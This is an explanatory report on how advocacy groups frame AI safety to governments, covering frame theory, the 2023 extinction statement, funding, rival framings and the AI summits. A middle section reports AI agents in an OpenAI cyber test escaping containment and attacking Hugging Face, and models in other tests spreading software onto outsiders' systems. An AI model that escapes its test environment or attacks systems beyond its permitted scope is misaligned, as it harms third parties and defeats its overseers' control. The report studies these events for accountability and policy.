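# How civil society presents AI safety to governments and international forums, and what builds trust

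## What is framing, and who speaks for civil society on AI safety?

Civil society consists of organised, non-profit groups outside government, such as campaigns, charities, unions, churches and research institutes. Since 2023, many of them have pressed governments and international meetings to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares how countries govern AI, counts associations, advocacy groups, research organisations, unions and community-based organisations as civil society. It assesses whether these groups help to shape, carry out or monitor AI policy.

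These groups do not all mean the same thing by "AI safety". Broadly, the term covers any work to prevent harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents that many writers use it more narrowly, for work on catastrophes and above all on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A minister who publicly supports AI safety may therefore mean protecting children from harmful chatbots, addressing the risks of superintelligence (AI that would surpass human ability across nearly all mental tasks), or both.

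### How a frame works

A frame is a selective way of presenting an issue. In *Framing*, the American communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not perform all four functions, and Entman thought that what it left out could matter as much to an audience as what it included.

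He also distinguished four places where frames exist: the communicator's mind, the text, the receiver's mind and the surrounding culture. These frames need not match. For example, a reader with firm beliefs may overlook a point that the writer stressed, or focus on one that the writer played down.

Entman's best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. When the options were described this way, 72 per cent chose the certain one. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options by how many people would die. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a two-thirds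 chance that all 600 would die. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

AI campaigners usually pick out different facts, with one talking about extinction and another about lost jobs, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reworded the same facts. A closer parallel is a survey Entman also cites, in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

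Sociologists who study protest movements divide framing into different tasks, because a movement needs people to act as well as agree. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) describes three, which Snow and Benford first set out in 1988. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame. Prognostic framing proposes a solution and a plan for achieving it. Motivational framing, which has no equivalent in Entman's list, gives people a reason to join in.

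How a group diagnoses a problem tends to constrain the solutions it proposes. A group that blames the arms industry will not propose the same solution as one that blames the Soviet Union. Groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s agreed about the threat but quarrelled bitterly over its cause. They variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, and one or both superpowers. Benford also found that activists who dwelt on the danger's severity and urgency came to feel less able to do anything about it, and compensated by appealing to duty. This finding comes from one movement, but people who warn of extinction from AI have reason to take note of it.

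### The one-sentence statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported over 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

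Entman's four functions show how little the sentence contains. The problem is extinction, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys its scale. The sentence doesn't specify how AI might kill everyone. It could be through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the systems, or through deliberate misuse. The cause is "AI", with no mention of the companies, governments or people who build it. The moral judgement is a ranking of priorities that blames nobody. The remedy, "mitigating", is an aim without any means, such as a law, treaty, regulator or pause.

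The motivational part addressed experts more than the public. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show worried scientists how many others shared their concern. Their press release, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), went a little further by calling for guardrails, new institutions and cooperation on the scale of past efforts against nuclear war. It also acknowledged that AI was already doing harm, but it proposed no specific policy.

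The gaps were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that the text was short so that scientists who disagreed about the likeliest risks or the best solutions could still sign it together. An earlier letter suggests that proposing a remedy would have lost signatories. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google refused to sign, but two months later executives from all three signed the sentence on extinction. The two texts also differed in length and organiser, so the call for a pause may not fully explain the difference, but it did give the companies a good reason not to sign.

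The statement was brief, so readers filled in what it left out. Morris (2026), in *VET*, observes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time. Headlines, however, implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. In Entman's terms, the frame in the communicator's mind differed from the frame in the receiver's.

Critics also faulted the extinction statement for naming no culprit. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research nonprofit that studies the harms of AI, had answered the pause letter with a text that performed all four functions of a frame, and it circulated that answer again on the day of the extinction statement. DAIR (2023) defined the problem as exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and concentrated power. It identified the cause as the people and corporations that deploy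 automated systems. Its judgement was: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Its remedy was regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out. The builders would hardly have signed a text that held them accountable.

Later campaigns have filled other gaps. ControlAI, which lobbies British politicians, begins its campaign statement with the 2023 sentence, adds that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 UK parliamentarians support the statement. It proposes a remedy but still doesn't blame anyone for the danger, and it mentions the heads of AI companies only as people who have warned of it.

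Omissions can also carry over from public statements into rules. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the AI safety field for neglecting anti-Black harm, argues that a preoccupation with catastrophe has shaped developers' safety frameworks, which set out when they must act on a danger. Most of these frameworks leave out harms such as discrimination. One of two exceptions is the chipmaker NVIDIA's, under which unlawful discrimination at scale triggers review by an independent ethics committee.

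### The groups, their demands and their money

Seven kinds of organisation do most of civil society's advocacy on AI safety. "Global Majority" here means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most of the world's people live.

| Kind | Examples | Usual demands | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigns | ControlAI, PauseAI, Future of Life Institute | A pause, a ban on superintelligence, or binding rules for the most powerful models | Wealthy donors, foundations, small gifts |
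| Digital rights groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now, European Digital Rights | Privacy, limits on surveillance, a right to challenge automated decisions | Foundations, individual supporters, some public grants |
| Consumer and child-safety groups | Common Sense Media, 5Rights Foundation | Products designed for children's safety, limits on companion chatbots, liability for harm | Foundations and donations |
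| Unions | AFL-CIO (US), Trades Union Congress (UK), SAG-AFTRA (US actors) | A say before employers bring in AI, limits on automated management, consent and pay for digital copies | Members' dues |
| Faith bodies | Holy See, Church of England, Southern Baptist Convention | Respect for human dignity, protection of children and workers | Gifts from believers, endowments |
| Global Majority coalitions | Al Sur (Latin America), African Internet Rights Alliance | A seat where others write the rules, protection from surveillance and data extraction | Foreign foundations, development agencies |
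| Research nonprofits | Center for AI Safety, DAIR, Ada Lovelace Institute | Testing, disclosure, independent scrutiny | Foundations, large donors |

Some groups and people fit more than one category. The Center for AI Safety does both research and advocacy. The Holy See governs the Catholic Church and also has the diplomatic standing of a state. Supporters of ControlAI's statement on superintelligence include Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's charity 5Rights, and the Bishops of Oxford and Hereford, who sit in the House of Lords.

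Unions can most easily explain who funds them. Most other groups depend on a few large donors, and opponents use this against them. When the pause letter appeared, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company that year. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends long-term funding on terms that keep donors' political and commercial interests out of a group's work, but few groups have such funding.

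American election spending has made it harder to tell who speaks for civil society. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, passes money to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on campaigns but may not give to candidates directly. It received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, according to Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Anthropic had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, and that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from other donors, whom Public First Action would not name. Anthropic's funding also blurs the line between civil society and industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic beside OpenAI among the companies and executives who together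 gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups.

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a survey of grassroots safety groups, says that little of this wealth reaches grassroots organisers. Gates founded one such group. The groups wrote most of the entries themselves and want donations, so the survey is partly a fundraising appeal.

### What trust consists of

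Politicians cannot check most technical claims about AI, so they have to decide whom to rely on. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Trust depends on how you judge the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence (competence, honesty and goodwill). Aristotle named much the same qualities when he described what makes a speaker believable. Researchers use similar qualities to measure trust in experts, for example in the 14-question scale of *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. The 68-country survey behind *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* adds openness, such as a readiness to take feedback.

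Competence, honesty and goodwill don't always go together. Competence is specific to a field, so a pioneer of neural networks may know little about drafting a law. Because goodwill takes time to show, Mayer and colleagues proposed that honesty matters more early in a relationship and goodwill more later. Critics of the 2023 statement questioned its signatories' honesty and goodwill, which they could do without doubting that Hinton understands neural networks. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in an interview with Popular Science.

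Mayer and colleagues built their model for two parties inside an organisation, and it stretches less easily to larger bodies. At least three relationships matter in AI advocacy:

- Trust in a messenger is a listener's trust in whoever delivers the warning, be it a scientist, a bishop or a bereaved parent.
- Trust between groups decides whether organisations will sign each other's letters and share contacts. It is thin in places. DAIR described the Future of Life Institute as an adherent of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, and called that philosophy dangerous.
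- Trust between states is a government's belief that a rival would return cooperation and not exploit it. Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, separates strategic trust, which depends on information about the other side's interests, from generalised trust, a belief that others are trustworthy in general.

Two parties who distrust each other can still cooperate if an outside control would punish cheating. Mayer and colleagues make this point about employees, and it also applies to arms inspections.

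### Routes to power

An open letter is the easiest way to reach a government. Its influence depends on the standing of its signatories, which is why the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature on its letter by email or personal contact. A briefing is a private meeting at which a group explains the issue to a legislator or an aide and makes a specific request. ControlAI asks parliamentarians to put their names and faces to its statement, and offers a draft bill to anyone willing to introduce it.

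When a ministry, regulator or parliamentary committee opens a consultation, anyone can send a written submission without needing contacts. *AI Literacy* (2026) ranks public comment among the modest forms of participation, below labour organising and community control of data. Officials can ignore the submissions. Hearings get more attention because witnesses speak in public and on the record, but the committee chooses the witnesses. In September 2025, for example, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

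At international meetings, governments negotiate, while civil society mostly works through side events, the panels and workshops held around the official programme. These meetings include the AI summits, which governments have hosted since 2023, and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

Litigation requires a claimant who has suffered harm and a law that already covers it. It therefore suits child-safety groups, unions and rights organisations far better than campaigns about human extinction, because the harm those campaigns warn of has not happened. Public officials can also sue. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modelling the case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

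Groups that aren't invited to official meetings can still protest in the street, as PauseAI has done outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Unions can go further and strike, which puts direct pressure on employers. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA's actors struck for 118 days and won a contract that requires studios to get their consent before making digital replicas of them.

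## Which framings do advocacy groups use, and do they compete with one another?

Six framings cover most of what advocacy groups tell governments about AI. They blame different culprits and therefore ask for different remedies.

| Framing | Problem | Culprit | Usual remedy | Audience it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | People lose the ability to direct or stop very capable systems, and may die out as a result | Developers racing to build what nobody can yet control | A pause, a ban on superintelligence, an international agreement | Scientists, legislators with an interest in long-term risk |
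| National security | Attacks on networks and infrastructure, help with weapons, a rival's lead | Hostile states, criminals, careless laboratories | Government testing, monitoring, incident reports | Defence and intelligence officials |
| Human rights and present harms | Surveillance, discrimination, deepfakes, autonomous weapons | Companies and governments that deploy the systems | Bans on particular uses, enforcement of existing law, redress for victims | Courts, regulators, UN rights bodies |
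| Concentrated power and fairness between countries | A few firms and rich states take the gains and write the rules | Large technology companies and the governments that favour them | Competition law, public oversight, a seat for excluded countries | Critics of big business, Global Majority governments |
| Jobs and children | Layoffs, chatbots that harm minors | Employers, product designers | Bargaining rights, safer design, liability | Voters, parents, union members |
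| Defence of the human against the machine | AI takes over work, art, care and judgement that should belong to people | Firms that treat people as replaceable | Consent for digital copies, human decision-makers | Religious communities, artists, social conservatives |

Most organisations use several of these, as ControlAI does when it pairs extinction with national security.

### The six framings

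Groups that warn of extinction usually begin with the risk of losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has ranked this problem as the world's most pressing since 2016. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* warns that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute share this view. They expect the gravest harm from systems that nobody has built yet, so they want governments to act before companies build them.

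Scientists and unelected peers can judge such an argument on its merits, but campaigners have found it harder to persuade the public with it. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with extinction. The Centre, a European think tank, contrasts this with people's concern about nearer harms such as lost jobs, a claim that experiments on messages can test. Morris adds that extreme warnings might provoke violence, and cites the person who attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early 2026 and tried to set fire to the company's headquarters.

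Framing AI as a national security issue gives advocacy groups access to ministries that rarely deal with charities. Nate Soares directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants AI development to stop well short of superintelligence. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment* that he thinks a lot can change once security officials notice a serious threat. Think tanks that specialise in this framing ask for monitoring and incident reports, which governments already demand of other dangerous industries.

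A security argument for AI safety can just as easily justify building AI faster. If a campaigner tells a defence minister that AI could be a decisive weapon, the minister may reply that the country needs more of it. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised a January 2026 memo in which the US Defense Department called for "Military AI Dominance" and apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise human judgement over the use of force.

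Human rights groups base their arguments on past harms and existing laws. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) finds that generative AI systems built on unlawful copying from the web depend on mass invasions of privacy, enable discrimination, and threaten freedom of expression and thought. Human Rights Watch campaigns against autonomous weapons and seeks a treaty. Common Dreams reported that the organisation and a Harvard Law School clinic examined such weapons against six principles of human rights law before calling on states to prohibit and regulate them.

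Judges, regulators and UN officials know how to handle rights claims. But these claims, like lawsuits, normally need an identifiable victim, and human extinction has no victims yet. Amnesty's finding is also very broad. Amnesty condemns how companies have collected data for a whole class of products, and few governments seem ready to act on that.

Some advocacy groups focus on concentrated power, arguing that AI's separate harms stem from who owns the technology. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, objected to the White House's AI Action Plan on these grounds. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, said the plan was "written by and for tech billionaires".

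Between countries, the same argument becomes one about fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also argues that the account given by Western critics who stress present harms fits the global South poorly, citing Kenya, which suffered from organised misinformation before today's language models existed. Global Majority governments have good reason to listen to this framing, but it is incomplete, because wider ownership of AI would not by itself make AI safe, and a government that feels left out may want to build more AI.

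Job losses and harm to children are the easiest AI concerns to explain to voters. Unions and child-safety groups can point to a laid-off member or a bereaved family, and they ask for things that legislators have voted on before. But these remedies are narrow, and a company could fit every chatbot with age checks and still train a system that it can't control. The two causes also have different opponents, since unions confront the employers who buy AI and children's charities confront the firms that design it.

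One framing defends humans against machines by arguing that people should keep some tasks for themselves, even where a machine would do them well. The Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025, holds that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Actors and voice artists start from a similar idea when they demand control over digital copies of themselves. This framing reaches religious and conservative listeners who don't respond to arguments about algorithmic discrimination.

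It is hard to turn into a bill, though, because legislators must first agree which activities are properly human. Talk of a contest with machines also encourages people to see software as a rival with a will. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, warns that organisations that talk this way may overstate AI's independence and obscure the human decisions behind it. That warning became a subject of political debate in the summer of 2026.

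### One incident, four accounts

In July 2026 all these groups had to explain the same event. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents, which take a long series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. Hundreds of agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, whose platform millions of developers use to share AI models and data.

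In *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, Avcioglu (2026) reports that AI agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and took private code. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible. It also said the attack had not affected its customers' data.

People who worry about loss of control focused on the fact that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the attack did real harm even though no human was in the loop and nobody intended it. He took it as clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents safely. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that developers had long expected an incident of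 this kind and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one. Soares drew the most drastic conclusion, that the attack was a warning not to make the models smarter. He said that heeding it would probably require global collaboration, including talks with China.

Security specialists described the attack in less alarming terms. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed it at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control). The Institute chose that level because the agents had reached real systems outside the test and had shown several warning signs at once.

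The think tank compared the case with incidents at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In all of them, the testers had disabled some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The think tank wanted to know who else had been harmed, what instructions the agents had received, and what a standard incident report should contain. It blames hardly anyone, which may help with officials who need the companies' cooperation.

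Consumer and technology-accountability groups did have someone to blame. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a letter of 31 July 2026 from the American consumer group Public Citizen and its allies, traced the attack to decisions by OpenAI, which had designed the test, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards. The groups asked Congress to investigate and to set legally binding safety standards.

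Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, went further, saying in an interview the institute published that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack entirely. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision, and Governance Intelligence repeated his objection for company boards.

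In November, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gave the fullest version of this account, setting out what OpenAI's managers could have known and when. On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. Further alerts followed in June and early July. OpenAI took partial measures, restarted the tests on 7 July, and did not begin shutting down the models until 23 July. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" because it makes the attack look like something that happened to OpenAI. They argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence.

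A human rights group would start with the people affected, asking whose personal data the agents had reached, which rights that infringed, and who owed those people notice and compensation. The Hugging Face attack fits this framing poorly because the known losses fell mainly on a company. One of the Anthropic incidents would fit better, because software that a model released during a test ran on fifteen systems belonging to people unconnected to the test.

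Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, came closest to a rights framing in the days after the disclosure. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quoted her saying that she would have expected someone to go to prison, and that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what OpenAI had done. Human rights lawyers would recognise her complaint about impunity, but she didn't identify anyone whose rights OpenAI had violated.

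The dispute over wording reflects a factual disagreement. Khlaaf thinks ordinary engineering would have prevented the attack, while Toner thinks nobody knows how to prevent such attacks. Enforceable engineering standards might be enough if Khlaaf is right. If Toner is right, they would help for now but could fail against stronger systems, and a pause would be easier to defend. The timeline of this attack supports Khlaaf, because OpenAI had warnings and carried on, but it doesn't show what would happen with more capable models. The incidents at Anthropic and at the British institute suggest that one company's carelessness isn't the whole explanation, although the testers had left similar gaps each time.

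OpenAI also stood to gain from an account that made its models seem extraordinary. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued that the company's apology also served as an advertisement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay and colleagues that when OpenAI tells stories about dangerous models, investors hear that the models are powerful.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

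Suspicion of the industry's motives also drives the longest-running quarrel among these groups. Critics say extinction warnings divert attention and money from the damage AI is already doing. This criticism spread quickly in 2023. That summer, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. A House of Lords committee later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

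The critics give several reasons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which eases the pressure on them to repair the harms they cause now. He thinks politicians also use the subject to cover their failure to deal with existing problems, and that it can worsen an arms race between countries. Gebru calls the warnings a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, has said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. All these criticisms rest on the fact that attention is limited and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a dramatic warning can dominate a debate.

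Critics can add that the warnings misrepresent what experts worry about. Ananya Karanam and colleagues at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 per cent of answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). A further 4 per cent named controlling AI or aligning it with human values. But the question asked for each researcher's greatest worry, so the results don't show how many also take extinction seriously. The survey also came before the incidents of 2026.

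Defenders of the warnings reply that how few people are worried is a poor guide to risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether doing so crowds out other subjects.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of that question directly, with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The first experiment recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

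Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. The second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

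Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table gives the average change, in points on the scale, among people who read the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
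| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.*

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After the correction, the headlines had a modest effect on the risk they described and did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harms. In the first study, they slightly raised ratings of immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

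One result favours the distraction charge. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The third study was larger and had every participant rate every statement, whereas the second used one statement per category. In the third study, ratings rose by 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among Americans. The third study had no British participants, so the effect could differ in Britain.

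The experiments therefore count against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. But participants read only five short texts online in one sitting, and a few minutes of reading can't reproduce the effects of months of news coverage.

Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas grant money, front-page space and time for parliamentary hearings are limited. Buolamwini and Thorstad are worried about how those limited resources are used. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

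The evidence on institutions is thin and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the 2023 extinction statement, and it covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the testing of powerful models. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation promised the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after promising $570,000 over five years in 2021. But at the first AI summit, in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with severe dangers from the most advanced models, and only one dealt with effects on society. Most developers' safety frameworks still leave out discrimination. These facts don't show what governments, donors and companies would have done without the extinction campaign.

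Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, once argued that concern about AI catastrophe distracts from present harms, but he has withdrawn that argument. He concluded that it had distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the people who fear catastrophe and the people who fight present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

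Some writers who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that arguments about bias made the word "safety" partisan in Washington, so officials stopped listening before they heard about loss of control. These writers haven't measured this effect any better than their opponents have measured the one they complain about.

### Have the camps drawn together?

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 sentence on extinction, it proposes a firm remedy.

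People could sign the statement for any one of several reasons, which broadened its support. Its short introduction lists concerns from nearly every row of the first table: people becoming economically obsolete, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security, and extinction. Sociologists who study protest movements call joining separate framings behind one cause "frame bridging".

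The signatories were an unusual mix. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama, also signed. Others included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly America's highest-ranking military officer; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Prince Harry and Meghan; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. By 12 November, ControlAI (2025) was reporting over 100,000 signatures on a call to ban superintelligence. *AI Safety Briefing*, a 2026 campaign leaflet, gives more than 136,000 for the statement.

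The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign. The campaign lost its industry supporters by proposing a firm remedy, but the remedy may have made the text more acceptable to people who distrust the industry. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched a month earlier, and a September 2026 call for a moratorium took demands for firm limits to the United Nations.

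These signatures are weaker evidence about the dispute over whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. People on the left and right signed the statement, as did soldiers and clergy, but its best-known supporters were not the researchers who had accused the extinction camp of ignoring those harms. Signing also doesn't commit a celebrity to share money, staff or contacts, or to support a particular bill.

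Public Citizen's letter after the Hugging Face attack brought together groups that disagree about which harms matter most. Its more than 40 signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, another AI safety campaign group, as well as the Black Voters Matter Fund, the National Association of Voice Actors, Common Cause and many climate groups. But FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* described them as public interest and left-leaning groups, whereas the superintelligence statement drew signatories who vote differently.

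The letter's wording shows how groups that see the problem differently can agree on one text. It describes a system that escaped containment and planned an attack by itself, as someone worried about loss of control would. It then blames OpenAI's decisions, as Khlaaf would. Public Citizen also cited both the attack and the sexual deepfakes that people had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, as proof that voluntary promises fail. In another statement, it spoke of national security.

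The borrowing went both ways. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, asked people to imagine a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilt into the surrounding community. According to Combs, he said nobody would marvel at the chemical, and people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails. His organisation was behind the 2023 pause letter, which DAIR had attacked for failing to hold builders to account.

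Remedies have been easier to agree on than causes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the attack by calling for mandatory independent testing, mandatory incident disclosure and international cooperation, all of which groups in several of the camps could support. More than three months later, Nguyen and colleagues were still arguing that the usual description of the attack protects OpenAI. A public-interest law nonprofit has since sued the company over the attack, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. Even that lawsuit describes the agents as "rogue", which suggests that people can use the word and still demand accountability.

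AI companies complicate any alliance between advocacy groups. In September 2026, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* in The Indian Express reported that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for slower development of powerful AI. Campaigners for a pause could welcome the support, but it gave people who think that talk of danger serves the industry another reason for suspicion.

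The difference in diagnosis will matter most when legislators draft a law. A law to prevent loss of control would apply to the few most capable models and require tests before companies train or release them. A law for corporate accountability could cover any AI company whose negligence does harm, including the makers of much weaker systems, but it would mostly take effect after the harm was done. A single statute could do both, but if Congress would pass only one part, the groups that signed Public Citizen's letter would have to decide which to give up.

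## What happened to safety as the theme of the AI summits?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and participants have disagreed throughout about which harms deserve attention. Britain called the first, at Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit. Safety was still the main subject when South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France then held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

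The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they follow no common procedure and that nobody formally checks whether governments and companies have kept their earlier promises. A new host can therefore let a theme lapse without anyone having to argue against it.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

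The UK government's guest list for the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. Half of the industry guests were headquartered in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The 46 academic and civil society bodies included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but many were universities and none was a trade union.

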